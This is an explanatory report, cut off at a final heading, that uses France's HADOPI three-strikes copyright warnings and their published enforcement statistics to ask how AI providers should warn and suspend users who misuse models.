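# What France's HADOPI record shows about warning AI users before cutting off their access

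## What is a graduated response, and why compare French file sharing with AI misuse?

A graduated response is enforcement that starts with warnings and moves to heavier measures only if the enforcer sees the same conduct again. The term became common in copyright policy in the 2000s, when the music and film industries wanted a way to deal with the millions of people who copied files from one another online. Suing them one by one was slow and unpopular. Under the usual proposal, nicknamed "three strikes", an internet provider would warn a customer twice and could then slow the connection, block certain sites, or suspend or end the service.

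France wrote such a system into law in 2009 and created a public authority to run it, known by its French initials, HADOPI. Arcom, the country's audiovisual and digital regulator, has run it since January 2022. By the end of 2022, the two bodies had issued more than 13.5 million warnings, according to Arcom's *Fighting against Piracy in 2022* (2023).

AI providers now do something similar to users who break their rules. A provider is a company that offers a model through an app or a programming interface and controls the accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how a user who repeatedly sends prompts that violate policy may receive a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. Misuse here means any use that breaks the provider's rules by causing or risking harm, from mass-produced spam to help with a weapon. What do fifteen years of French warnings show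 about whether, when and how often a provider should warn such a user before cutting off access?

### File sharing and the IP address

Peer-to-peer software lets computers exchange files directly, without a central server. Arcom's *Glossaire thématique des termes techniques utilisés dans la procédure de réponse graduée* (2023), which the regulator wrote for prosecutors and judges, explains how it works. The software cuts a film into pieces. A user who wants the film requests pieces from people who already have them, until the software can rebuild the whole file. Each user also sends pieces to others, which matters in law because a person who downloads a film this way is normally also making it available to strangers.

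Sending a piece of a file also reveals the user's address, because the receiving computer has to know where the piece came from. Anyone who joins the exchange can therefore note the other participants' addresses. According to *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026), rights holders collected these addresses on peer-to-peer networks and passed them to HADOPI, which then asked internet access companies for the names and contact details behind them. La Quadrature du Net campaigns for digital rights and fought the system in court for seven years. This method does not catch people who stream a film from a website, because they send nothing to other viewers.

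The rights holders recorded an IP address, the number a network uses to deliver data to the right place. The public IP address, which Arcom compares to a licence plate, identifies the box that links a home to the internet. Private addresses distinguish the laptops and phones inside the home, but the French procedure does not use them. Some access companies change a customer's public address every few hours or weeks, so the company needs both the address and the exact time it was recorded to look up the subscriber, the person who holds the contract.

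That person may be a parent, a landlord or a café owner, while the person who shared the film was a teenager, a tenant or a customer on the wifi. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 95504*, the deputy Bernard Carayon told the culture minister that other people can use or even hijack an address, and asked what protected subscribers from injustice. The reply began with the duty every subscriber already had.

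French law gets round this problem by requiring the holder of an internet connection to ensure that nobody uses it to copy or share protected works without permission. The Conseil d'État's *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2026) sets out the rule in full. A subscriber who fails to do so despite the warnings may be guilty of gross negligence (*négligence caractérisée*), a minor offence with a maximum fine of €1,500 for an individual. Prosecutors don't have to prove who did the downloading. Infringement itself carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €300,000, as Arcom's *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025) explains, but investigators must find the actual sharer to support that charge. A minister's written answer to the Assemblée nationale presented the negligence offence as the milder course, meant to take private downloading out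 of ordinary infringement law, with its potentially very heavy penalties.

### The French system in dates

Arcom and the Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy*, a summary of the court's 2026 ruling, supply most of the chronology:

- June and October 2009: Parliament passes the two laws that set up the graduated response.
- Early October 2010: HADOPI sends its first notices by e-mail.
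- July 2013: the government ends suspension of the connection as a penalty for gross negligence.
- 1 January 2022: Arcom takes over from HADOPI.
- 30 April 2024: the EU's Court of Justice accepts the system, subject to conditions.
- 30 April 2026: the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, finds those conditions unmet.

The 2013 entry is narrower than it looks. *Illegal Downloading* (Blocman, 2013) reports that courts had suspended only one subscriber's access for negligence, for 15 days. Judges could still suspend the access of a person convicted of infringement itself for up to a year.

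The two later rulings concern privacy. Each time the authority connects a subscriber's name with the works that somebody shared, it learns a little about that household's tastes, and possibly about its politics or sexuality. The European court therefore allowed the authority to make this connection twice for the same person, but required approval from a court or an independent body before a third time. French rules did not require this approval. Until the government issues new rules, the Conseil d'État lets Arcom connect names and works only to send the first two warnings, and only if the internet provider has stored the data properly. The storage condition does not apply if the suspected offence is serious. La Quadrature du Net concluded that the regulator had become "a giant spam machine". That is a campaigner's phrase, but the underlying point is fair, because France can currently do very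 little to enforce its warnings.

### How people reach an AI model

Most people use an AI model through an app or website, usually with an account. Some chatbots also answer unregistered visitors, in which case the provider has no account to warn. Software developers more often use a programming interface, or API, which lets their own programs send prompts to the provider's computers and receive answers. A secret key identifies the customer making each request. In both cases, the model runs on machines the provider controls, so the provider can refuse the next request.

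Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model and run it at home, where nobody can cut off their access. Kevin Klyman of Stanford surveyed 30 developers in 2024 and found that 12 openly released the weights of their flagship model series (*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*). Publishers of open weights often attach rules of use to the licence, but once the weights are out, developers can enforce those rules only by monitoring for misuse and going to court, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Caps on the volume of use have the same limit, and according to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), they are likely mainly where one party controls the model centrally. A company that hosts somebody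 else's open model can still cut off its own customers.

The provider of a hosted model, like HADOPI, cannot always be sure that the account holder is the person who misused the service. An account is usually easier to tie to one person than a household's IP address is, but people share passwords and thieves steal them. The problem is worse with API access, because a firm that builds a product on a model may send prompts from thousands of its own customers under a single key. If the provider bans that key, it punishes all of them for what one customer typed. But the provider has better evidence of what happened, since it can read the prompt and the answer, while HADOPI had an IP address, some details of the work and the name of a file.

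### What a warning or a suspension can do

A sanction can inform people, deter them or incapacitate them, and much of the confusion about "whether warnings work" comes from running these together.

HADOPI's first e-mails were meant both to inform and to deter. They told subscribers that they had failed in their duty of supervision and reminded them to secure their connection, according to *HADOPI Sends Out the First Warning E-Mails* (Blocman, 2010). A parent who had never heard of peer-to-peer software could learn of the problem this way and respond by changing the wifi password or removing a program. A news report from that week, *France launches warnings to web pirates* (2010), described the e-mails as warnings of legal action to come. Such warnings deter people only if they believe the consequence will follow. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) likewise treats punishment after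 AI misuse as a way to make the next attempt less attractive.

Incapacitation means taking away a user's means to act, which a warning cannot do. A suspended subscriber cannot share files over that line, whatever their views on copyright or willingness to comply, but the rest of the household cannot use it for e-mail either. Incapacitation can also be partial, and it need not single anyone out to slow misuse. In a scenario in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a company discovers that users are adapting its model to dangerous new purposes, so it restores a cap on prompts per hour for everyone except a few safety-critical customers on an approved list.

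A warning may threaten users without telling them what they did wrong. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) describes how its author's first prompt to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, then new, set off an automatic warning that threatened suspension. In August 2022, other users discussing such warnings assumed that lists of forbidden words triggered them, but the author's experiments suggested that a second AI judged the prompts. This is one angry user's account, but the problem was wider. Of ten leading developers in a 2023 index that Klyman cites, only two gave users any justification when they enforced their rules. People who have to guess which rule they broke will find it hard to comply, however much the threat worries them.

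Enforcers can also learn from warnings. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) draws on interviews with people who do moderation work. One of them said that most people who break a platform's rules do not do it again, and at least one colleague agreed.

If so, a first warning stops users who made an honest mistake and reveals which users are acting deliberately, because they carry on. The interviewees think that carrying on justifies something harsher, such as blocking the device. Their view is professional judgement, not measurement, and it assumes that the enforcer can safely wait for a second offence.

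If HADOPI warns a subscriber and nobody records that address again, the subscriber may have learned about the problem and fixed it, or may have feared a fine, or the household may have moved to streaming, which the system could not detect. Arcom calls the procedure a teaching tool and also credits it with a deterrent effect, but a count of people who were not caught again cannot separate the two. If most of the effect came from informing people, it carries over to AI users who misunderstood a rule, but hardly at all to those who knew exactly what they were doing. A single 15-day suspension for negligence gives an AI provider almost no evidence about incapacitation.

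### Where the comparison comes from

Explicit proposals for a "three strikes" system for AI are few and weak. Silicon Forward's *The OpenClaw Ban*, a post on an anonymous website, compares a sequence of warning, temporary ban and reinstatement to a "three-strikes" framework and predicts that something like it will become an industry standard. The post is not evidence that any provider had copyright enforcement in mind. OpenAI described its own graduated response in 2023 without mentioning France. Because providers built their systems without citing the French one, any lesson from France has to rest on similarities in design.

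YouTube and Facebook are closer to AI providers than the French system was, because they also write the rules, watch for violations and control the accounts. In France, rights holders detected violations, internet access companies supplied the names, and only a court could punish. Both platforms begin with a warning, as *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes. On YouTube, each strike after the warning temporarily restricts posting, and a user who gets three strikes within 90 days loses the channel. On Facebook, strikes two to six temporarily limit particular features, and further strikes restrict posting for increasingly long periods. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Klyman quotes, require providers to act against illegal use through measures such as warnings, limits on functions, and suspension or termination of service, but do not fix an order.

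France is still worth studying because so much of its record is public. The steps are in statute, the authority published its counts, the government openly abandoned a penalty, and courts examined the whole arrangement. AI developers have made far less public. In the 2023 index, three of the ten developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies.

Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, has warned against relying too heavily on the parallel between file sharing and generative AI. On the panel in *What's Past is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025), Bridy argued that file sharing is one application with one narrow use, while AI is a general-purpose technology that will lead to many thousands of applications. Bridy was discussing copyright, on which Google is itself in litigation, rather than warnings to users, but the objection has some force here too. HADOPI policed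 a single kind of conduct and could send much the same notice to everyone. An AI provider's rules cover spam, harassment, malware and weapons, and there is no obvious reason to give someone who asks for help with a pathogen as many warnings as someone who trips a filter on sexual images.

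## How did a French subscriber get from a first email to a court?

Claire Morel, a subscriber invented for this example, lives in Lyon with her 19-year-old son, Théo. The internet contract is in her name. In January 2024, Théo installs BitTorrent, a common kind of peer-to-peer software, and downloads a recent comedy without paying for it. Her case then follows the rules that the Conseil d'État set out in points 11 to 13 of its April 2026 decision. That decision also put the later steps on hold, and Rees (2026), in *Hadopi : Matignon attaqué pour n'avoir pas respecté une décision de justice*, reported in September that the prime minister had still not acted on it. The example therefore uses the procedure as Arcom applied it before the ruling.

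### From an address to a name

A sworn agent working for rights holders joins the exchange, receives a piece of the comedy from Théo's laptop and notes the Morels' public IP address, the time, the film's title and the file name. The agent records this in a formal report, which a trade association or collecting society files with Arcom. The national cinema centre can also file reports, a single rights holder can submit a bailiff's record, and a prosecutor can pass on information. Rights holders filed 2,348,948 reports in 2024, according to Arcom's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), down from more than 9.1 million in 2019.

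Within Arcom, one member of the board and a group of sworn officials handle these files under a duty of professional secrecy. They check the report and ask the Morels' internet provider which customer had the IP address at that moment. The provider replies with Claire's name, postal address, e-mail addresses and telephone number. It can't name Théo, because he isn't its customer.

Access companies often could not name the subscriber. IPv4 addresses, the older type, had run short, so the companies put several customers behind the same public address. An address and a time then pointed to a group of households. *Hadopi turns three* (Horten, 2013) reports that companies matched 88% of the addresses to a subscriber during HADOPI's first three years. Arcom told the Assemblée nationale in its 2025 study that the rate had fallen to 59% by 2021.

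The remedy was the source port, an extra number attached to a connection, which lets the access company tell apart customers who share an address. A decree of December 2021 allowed the regulator to use it, but the access companies took until 2023 to put it into service. The identification rate rose to 76% at the end of 2023, 89% a year later and 91% in 2025.

Most of that rise only made up for a decline since the system's early years. In 2021, it could not match about four in ten recorded IP addresses to a subscriber, so it sent no warning for them. Whether a household escaped a warning this way depended on how its internet provider assigned addresses, not on how much anyone there had copied.

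Better matching does not help identify people who share files from somewhere other than home. Sacem, the French music rights society, estimates that 15 to 30% of the music infringements agents record each day come from sources such as seedboxes, which are private servers in data centres that store and exchange files. The IP address in the report is then the server's, so a household's internet provider cannot use it to identify the person.

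### Three notices

Claire's first notice arrives by e-mail in late February, within Arcom's two-month deadline for sending it. Article L. 331-20 of the intellectual property code requires the notice to include a reminder of her duty to watch over the connection, an order to comply, and a warning about the penalties.

For years the notice did not name the film or song. Subscribers contacted HADOPI 73,210 times in 2012–13, and 82% of those calls and e-mails concerned the content of the notice. According to the French news site Numerama, which Horten cites, people wanted to know what HADOPI was accusing them of downloading. Since a 2021 reform, the regulator has been able to name the work in the notice.

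Claire could call Arcom, the regulator, for advice. Arcom had about 5,700 exchanges with subscribers in 2024, by telephone, e-mail and post. It reports that some subscribers, usually in a family setting, had a poor grasp of the software involved, and that once they understood how the program shared files, they could identify the problem and uninstall it. Claire doesn't call, but she tells Théo to stop. He promises to, but he leaves the program running, and it keeps sending pieces of the comedy to strangers.

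In June an agent records the address again. Under Article L. 331-20, Arcom can send a second notice only if the conduct recurs within six months, as it has here. The second notice contains the same information as the first, but the e-mail now comes with a letter that Claire must sign for. The signature proves when the letter reached her, and a twelve-month period begins on that date.

In November an agent records the address for the third time. Under article R. 331-12, Arcom sends Claire another letter that she must sign for, warning that she may face prosecution. She has 15 days to send her comments. She may also ask for a hearing and bring a lawyer. Nobody has fined her yet, and her connection works as before.

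Under article R. 331-14, the board member in charge of the procedure then decides whether to send the file to the public prosecutor. In its first three years, HADOPI considered 663 files at this stage and referred only 51 of them. In 2024, Arcom referred 43%.

Three sightings are therefore enough, and they can be well over a year apart. The steps show how often the authority wrote to a household but reveal little about how much it copied, so a household that shares one film three times may be on the same step as one that shares a thousand films. Rights holders often reported the same subscriber many times, which Horten says is why more than 19 million early reports shrank to 7.7 million before HADOPI turned to the access companies.

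### Why Claire and not Théo?

Arcom's file shows that somebody used Claire's connection to share a film, but not who. The case against her therefore rests on the subscriber's duty under article L. 336-3 to watch over the connection. Article R. 335-5 defines the offence of gross negligence.

The offence has three parts, as Spitz (2018), in *Survey shows that the French graduated response fights online copyright infringement efficiently*, explains:

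- The subscriber, without a legitimate reason, did not secure the connection or was careless about doing so.
- The authority had already recommended that the subscriber secure it.
- Somebody used the connection for infringement within a year of that recommendation.

The warning is therefore part of the offence. If Arcom had never written to Claire, the prosecutor would have no negligence case against her, however many films had passed through her wifi. This also explains why the letter requires a signature, which gives the prosecutor proof of the date.

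When Claire received her first e-mail in February, she had not yet committed gross negligence, and a French prosecutor could not pursue a subscriber for it without a prior warning. The e-mail was therefore a required step rather than an act of leniency. An AI provider's warning is normally lenient, because the user has already broken the rule when it arrives and the provider could have suspended the account instead.

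Claire also has a possible legal defence that does not depend on Théo. The law requires her to be diligent, but she does not have to guarantee that no file is ever shared over her connection. If a subscriber had changed the password and removed the program before an intruder hijacked her connection, she could argue that she had followed the instructions in the notices. It is harder to say how much a parent must do about an adult son with his own laptop, and the court must decide what counts as a "legitimate reason".

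Théo, by contrast, infringed copyright in January when he made the film available, an offence that requires no warning. His maximum fine is two hundred times Claire's, and he could also go to prison, but investigators must first establish that he shared the film himself. Arcom can refer a case to prosecutors for either offence, and if Théo admitted to the police that he had shared the film, the prosecutor could charge him with infringement. In February 2024 the justice ministry sent prosecutors a circular that restated the difference between the two offences and advised them on which to choose.

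Organisations have the same duty as Claire. A company or association that ignores the notices risks a fine of up to €7,500 for gross negligence, and up to €1.5 million if a court convicts it of infringement.

### How many households reached each step

Claire's case is rare. Spitz gives HADOPI's counts for its first seven years and, separately, for the last twelve months of that period. TorrentFreak's *2.6M Piracy Reports Against French Users Resulted in 234 Financial Penalties* gives the figures for 2023, and Arcom's annual report gives those for 2024. Each percentage in the table is a share of the number directly above it.

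| | Oct 2010 – Oct 2017 | Nov 2016 – Oct 2017 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notices | 9,427,718 | 1,853,323 | 137,578 | 124,522 |
| Second notices | 846,018 (9%) | 160,000 (9%) | 32,894 (24%) | 33,631 (27%) |
| Third-step cases | 7,886 (0.9%) | 2,497 (1.6%) | 3,844 (12%) | 3,765 (11%) |
| Referrals to a prosecutor | 2,146 (27%) | 847 (34%) | 1,526 (40%) | 1,610 (43%) |
| Penalties | 189 sentences (9%) | – | 234 financial penalties (15%) | about 450 financial penalties (28%) |

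The shares are approximate because some second notices sent in 2024 followed first notices sent in 2023, and a prosecutor may take a year or more to handle a file. The bottom row also mixes two measures, because the later figures include payments people made without a trial.

Over the first seven years, HADOPI sent about 50,000 first notices for every sentence that a court handed down. These counts alone don't show whether the other subscribers had stopped sharing files, because at every step they also depend on what the authority chose to do or had the staff to do. In the first three years, for example, internet providers identified a subscriber behind 6.7 million IP addresses, but HADOPI sent only 1.9 million first notices. Detecting the same household more than once may explain part of the gap.

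As the later columns show, Arcom sent 93% fewer first notices in 2024 than HADOPI had sent in the year to October 2017, yet it referred almost twice as many cases. Referrals rose from one for every 2,200 first notices to one for every 77. The maximum fine for gross negligence was the same in both years, so a subscriber who judged the danger by the penalty in the notice would have seen no change, although the risk of being referred to a prosecutor had grown nearly thirtyfold.

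The number of referrals changed little, from 1,484 in 2021 to 1,395 in 2022 and 1,526 in 2023. Over the same three years, reports from rights holders fell by two fifths, and better identification made up for only part of that drop. This is one reason to suspect that staffing affected the figures. TorrentFreak suggests that there may be quotas or limited processing capacity, or that a fixed group of people may ignore the notices. Both explanations could be true, and the annual totals are not enough to distinguish between them.

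### What the prosecutors did

A referral did not necessarily lead to a trial. Arcom learned of 999 judicial outcomes in 2024, up from 838 the year before, and 45% of them involved a payment. In 185 cases this was a *composition pénale*, an alternative to prosecution in which the person pays a fine. In another 162 it was a "citizen's contribution", an amount set by the prosecutor that goes to an association helping victims of crime. Together these make up about three quarters of the financial penalties, so most of the few subscribers who paid anything never stood trial. The outcomes without a payment were other alternatives to prosecution or cases the prosecutor dropped.

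In 2023, only 28% of outcomes involved a payment. Arcom attributes the later jump to the justice ministry's circular and to eight meetings that its board member held in 2024 with prosecutors whose handling of the files left room for improvement. In the first half of 2025, the share passed one half. It rose because prosecutors had begun to take the files more seriously, fourteen years after the first e-mails went out, and not because subscribers were behaving worse.

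The early penalties were small. Most of the 51 cases HADOPI referred in its first three years appear, by Horten's account, to have ended in fines of $50 to $600. One led to the 15-day suspension.

### What it cost

No published figure isolates the cost of the graduated response over the whole period, but several put limits on it. HADOPI's entire budget was €10.1 million in 2012, which also paid for its work in schools and its other duties. For 2024, after the merger, the Sénat's *L'Autorité de régulation de la communication audiovisuelle et numérique* (2025) puts Arcom's spending on "protecting creation in the digital age" at €6.96 million, three quarters of it on staff. That heading also covers other work, such as blocking pirate sites. Arcom's own study puts the cost of its action against piracy at about €2.2 million, and evidently counts fewer items.

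If the whole €6.96 million had gone on the graduated response, each of the roughly 162,000 notices Arcom sent in 2024 would have cost €43, excluding any share of rent and other overheads. The actual direct cost per notice must be lower. The penalties fell far short of the Sénat's total. Even at the €1,500 maximum for negligence, 450 payments would have brought in €675,000, and some of the money went to victims' associations.

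Much of the expense came from paying access companies to identify subscribers. Arcom lists this compensation and its own computer system as its two main running costs. A provider of AI models that registers its users has no equivalent of the compensation, because it already holds their accounts. In France, the obligation to reimburse the companies dates from the law of June 2009, and a decree and a price list of March 2017 set the terms. Arcom now suggests cutting part of the compensation because, it argues, the companies have had ample time to recover what they spent many years ago on systems to look up and transmit subscribers' details.

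## Did the warnings stop people sharing files?

The warnings probably stopped some people from sharing files, but nobody knows how many. Neither the authorities' figures nor the main academic studies compare subscribers who received a warning with similar subscribers who did not. The authorities' case that the warnings worked rests mostly on recipients who were not caught again, but most recipients would not have been caught again even if none had changed their habits.

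### The official case

HADOPI announced its success in March 2012, about eighteen months after the first e-mails. It reported that 95% of subscribers with one warning had not needed a second, and that 92% of those with two warnings and 98% of those at the third step had stopped sharing files. President Nicolas Sarkozy, who was about to stand for re-election, welcomed the results, according to The Register's *Sarkozy hails 'success' of Hadopi's pirate cops*.

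HADOPI also cited four estimates of how far peer-to-peer use had fallen: 17%, 29%, 43% and 66%. In *Evaluating Graduated Response* (2014), Rebecca Giblin, a law scholar at Monash University in Australia, tried to trace them. HADOPI credited the 17% to a report by IFPI, the international federation of record companies, but that report gave 26% and no method. The 29% came from a panel of people who had agreed to let software record their online activity, and who may therefore have behaved better than most. The 43% came from a company that sells anti-piracy services. The 66% came from ALPA, a French anti-piracy body allied with the Hollywood studios, whose head also claimed that nobody had downloaded a single French film between May and December 2011. None of the estimates came with a published method, so they are very weak evidence.

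The claim is now more modest. In its December 2025 study for the Assemblée nationale, Arcom reported that 75% of subscribers at each step do not repeat the conduct. It also reported that the number of peer-to-peer users in France fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025.

Arcom also asked subscribers what they did after a warning. In its 2025 survey, 65% said they had cut their illegal consumption, 57% had turned to a legal service, 50% had removed peer-to-peer software, 39% had secured their wifi and 33% had set up parental controls. Arcom quoted these results before publishing the survey, and did not say how many people it had asked or how it had chosen them. HADOPI's 2017 survey also reported 65%, but Spitz makes clear that the question then included people who only knew someone who had received a warning.

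People have a reason to tell a regulator that they obeyed it, and those who only cut down were still sharing files. The answers about wifi and software are the best evidence that the e-mails informed some households, because they describe a specific response to a specific message, but they don't give a reliable rate.

### Stopped, or not caught again?

Suppose HADOPI sends a first notice to 100 households. Call *r* the share of them that carry on sharing files. Call *p* the chance that a household that carries on receives a second notice within the six months that the law allows. The share that receives a second notice, *s*, is then:

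*s* = *r* × *p*

Only *s* appears in the published counts. If the procedure fails at any point between the agent detecting a household sharing files again and the second notice being sent, a household that never stopped looks the same in those counts as one that did.

Between 2010 and 2017, *s* was about 9%. This could mean that every warned household carried on and the system caught 9% of them again, or that three quarters stopped and the system caught 36% of the rest. Since *p* cannot exceed 100%, we can conclude only that at least 9% carried on. The table shows the value of *p* required for each possible share of households that carried on, both for the early period and for 2024, when second notices came to 27% of first ones.

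| Households that carry on (*r*) | *p* needed, 2010–2017 (*s* = 9%) | *p* needed, 2024 (*s* = 27%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 27% |
| 50% | 18% | 54% |
| 30% | 30% | 90% |
| 25% | 36% | 108% (impossible) |

The bottom right-hand cell is a problem for Arcom, because if 75% of households stopped after a first notice in 2024, the system would have had to catch more than 100% of the others, which is impossible. Some second notices followed first notices from 2023, when Arcom sent more of them. Dividing by the 2023 figure lowers *s* to 24% and the required *p* to 98%, but that detection rate is still hard to believe. An agent may well record a heavy sharer repeatedly within six months, but a household that shares one film and then another in the spring could easily escape detection. More than a quarter of households therefore probably carried on after a first notice.

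The rise in *s* from 9% to 27% is more likely to reflect a higher *p* than a large drop in the warnings' effectiveness, which is what it would mean if the count measured behaviour. Access companies could name more subscribers, and Arcom had far fewer reports to deal with. The people still using peer-to-peer software in 2024 may also have been more stubborn than those of 2012, which would raise *r*. The annual totals cannot separate these effects.

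A figure from 2017 gives a rare indication of *p*. Spitz reports that HADOPI said that year that 60% of cases needed no follow-up after a first notice. HADOPI had sent second notices to only about 9%. If the other 40% were households that agents had recorded again, HADOPI sent a second notice to fewer than one in four of them. At least 40% would then have carried on sharing files, far more than the 5% implied in 2012.

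Giblin made a similar objection using a model. It assumed that anyone who shared files had a 12% chance of receiving a notice in a given period, and that no recipient changed their behaviour. HADOPI had sent 2,004,847 first notices by July 2013, so the model predicted that 240,581 people would have received a second. The actual number was 201,288. But HADOPI sent its earliest second notices five months after its earliest first ones, so it had not had time to catch many recent recipients again. Counting only the first notices sent by February 2013 lowers the prediction to 191,982, slightly fewer than HADOPI sent. The record up to July 2013 is therefore what one would expect if the warnings had no effect.

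The weak part of Giblin's model is the 12% figure. It comes from a rough estimate of how many of the rights holders' reports led to action, but Giblin applied it to people, and one person can be the subject of many reports. In two cases that reached court, rights holders had reported one subscriber more than 100 times and the other almost 150 times. If every report carried its own 12% chance of a notice, five reports would give a 47% chance and twenty would give 92%. Frequent sharers who continued would then almost certainly have received a second notice, so the small number of second notices would suggest that many had stopped or gone elsewhere. Giblin acknowledges that better data might change the result. The model shows that the counts are compatible with the warnings having no effect, which is enough to refute the official inference, but it does not show that the warnings failed.

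The official figures for later steps are weaker still, because those steps needed more staff. Under Giblin's assumptions, there would have been 16,674 investigations at the third step by July 2013, but HADOPI had carried out 710. It could send over 100,000 first notices in a month but had never completed more than 64 investigations in one. A household that HADOPI had no time to investigate would count among the 92% that had "stopped".

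The six-month limit also distorts the figures. If an agent records a household again in the seventh month, the authority can only send another first notice. The same household may therefore appear several times among the first notices and never among the second. HADOPI did not publish how often this happened.

### What would have settled it

HADOPI could have measured *p* directly by sharing test films over ordinary home connections, with permission from rights holders, and recording how many connections received a notice and how soon. It could also have compared the number of reports about each household before and after its first notice, since reports are far more numerous than notices. But that comparison could exaggerate the warning's effect. A household is most likely to get caught in a month when it shares a lot, so its reports would tend to fall afterwards even without a warning.

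A random delay avoids the trap. Suppose HADOPI had drawn lots among the subscribers it had identified and held back the first notice from half of them for six months. If agents then recorded 18% of the unwarned households again and 9% of the warned ones, the warning would have halved the share that carried on. Nobody would need to know *p*, because it is the same for both groups and cancels out:

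9% ÷ 18% = (*r* warned × *p*) ÷ (*r* unwarned × *p*) = ½

In HADOPI's early years, internet providers identified the subscribers behind far more IP addresses than the number of notices it sent, so it probably had many unwarned households to compare with warned ones. If it had chosen the recipients at random, it would have had a comparison group at almost no cost. An AI provider could randomize its milder warnings in the same way and use its own logs to compare users who received them with users who didn't.

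The operators of the US Copyright Alert System repeated the French mistake. Large internet providers joined this voluntary scheme in 2013, and it sent customers up to six alerts before they faced a slower connection or a persistent message in the browser. Giblin reports that after six months the operators called the larger number of first-stage alerts an encouraging sign but published no figures. First-stage alerts would have outnumbered later ones whatever the customers did.

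### Music sales rose before the first e-mail

The best-known evidence in favour of the French law concerns music purchases rather than piracy. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. They used weekly data from the four largest record companies for July 2008 to May 2011. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in France to remove the effect of anything that raised sales everywhere.

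Until March 2009, French sales followed the same trend as those in the other countries. After that, France sold 22.5% more tracks than expected from the trend elsewhere, or about 491,000 a week instead of 401,000. Album sales rose by a similar proportion. Danaher and colleagues estimated the extra iTunes revenue at €13.8 million a year, if independent labels gained as much as the large ones.

The warnings cannot have started this rise, because HADOPI did not send any until the autumn of 2010. In March 2009, the National Assembly began to debate the bill and French Google searches for "HADOPI" shot up. The bill then threatened to cut off people's internet connections, and many may have thought it was already in force. If the law caused the rise, people were reacting to news of a penalty that no court had yet imposed.

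The same data offer a rough test of the warnings themselves. If the e-mails had added much, the gap between France and the other countries should have widened after autumn 2010. Danaher and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the gaps in successive six-month periods, and on their graph the gap may even have narrowed towards the end. A small effect might not show up in such data, particularly as few households had received a notice by May 2011.

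To test whether the law caused the rise in French sales, Danaher and colleagues compared types of music. Surveys by the record company EMI indicated that people copied rap and hip hop most, and classical, folk, jazz and Christian music least. Sales rose by 30% for rap and hip hop, 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for the least copied types. We would expect this order if former pirates were buying music, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

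The newspaper Le Monde found that French iTunes sales matched searches for "iPhone" more closely than searches for "HADOPI". This suggested another explanation for the sales, since people who buy an iPhone often buy music for it from Apple. Danaher and colleagues replied that Apple devices had spread at about the same rate in France as in the comparison countries. Spain had the largest increase in devices but no meaningful rise in iTunes sales relative to the others. This is a good answer to Le Monde, but it doesn't rule out every other change particular to France in 2009.

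Giblin points out that the rise did not appear in the wider market. French recorded-music sales fell by 2.7% in 2011 and 2.9% in 2012, a slightly faster average decline than in the two years before, while the decline slowed in Germany, Italy and Spain. The iTunes result can still reflect a real effect on a small part of the French music market, because digital sales made up only about a fifth of it in 2011. IFPI, which campaigned for such laws, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. The authors say they did the research independently, and their article passed peer review.

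*Graduated response policies to digital piracy* (Mckenzie, 2017) later examined the box office revenue of individual films in six countries with such policies and found no compelling evidence of an increase in any of them. Someone who stops copying films may not start buying cinema tickets, so this does not refute the iTunes result, but it also does not support the idea that such laws generally turn copiers into customers.

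### Did people share less if they expected to get caught?

For *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (2014), Arnold, Darmon and colleagues surveyed 2,000 French internet users in May 2012, with quotas for age, sex, region and occupation. Of these, 22% used peer-to-peer networks and 30% used direct downloads or newsgroups, which HADOPI did not monitor. Only 3.6%, or about 70 people, had received a warning. The researchers considered this too few to estimate the effect of a warning, so they examined whether people who thought they were more likely to be detected shared fewer files.

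Their mathematical model suggests why the answer might be no. In a simplified version of the law, the first detection brings a warning and the second a fine. Since the warning costs nothing, fear of it gives nobody a reason not to start sharing. It does give people a reason to share a little less, because that postpones the warning and brings them more time before a fine becomes possible. After the warning, a person stops if:

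*u*(*c*) − *u*ₙ ≤ *k* × *P*(*c*) × *F*

Here *u*(*c*) is the monthly benefit of using the monitored network for a share *c* of one's films and music, and *u*ₙ is the benefit of getting everything elsewhere. *P*(*c*) is the real monthly chance of detection, *k* measures how far the person over- or underestimates it, and *F* is the fine. Someone who believes they have a 1% chance each month of a €1,500 fine faces an expected cost of €15 a month. That person stops only if sharing is worth at most €15 a month more than the alternatives. A good alternative makes stopping easier, and in the model it may be a legal service or an unmonitored pirate site.

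A later model of the French law, in *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy*, uses different assumptions. In that model, a higher chance of detection can increase piracy, and only a heavier punishment is certain to reduce it.

The survey showed that the public overestimated how much the system detected. On average, respondents put the chance of detection at 36%, though almost a third put it below 10%. Two thirds wrongly believed HADOPI monitored direct downloads, and more than a third believed the same of streaming.

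In a simple comparison, people who put the chance of detection ten percentage points higher were one percentage point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. But the causation may run the other way, because someone who has shared files for years without trouble will conclude that the risk is low. Arnold and colleagues therefore looked at respondents who wrongly believed that HADOPI monitored people swapping files on USB sticks. This mistake raised their estimate of the risk but should have had no other connection with their use of peer-to-peer software. When the researchers used it to isolate the influence of perceived risk, they found no statistically significant effect and concluded that the law had no substantial deterrent effect.

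Their numbers do not support so firm a conclusion. The corrected estimate is larger than the one from the simple comparison, with ten points of extra perceived risk going with five points less file sharing. But it is very imprecise, with a 95% range from about eleven points less to one point more. Their own statistical check also found no significant sign that the simple comparison was biased. The survey is therefore compatible with either no deterrence or a fair amount of it.

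### Where the file sharers went

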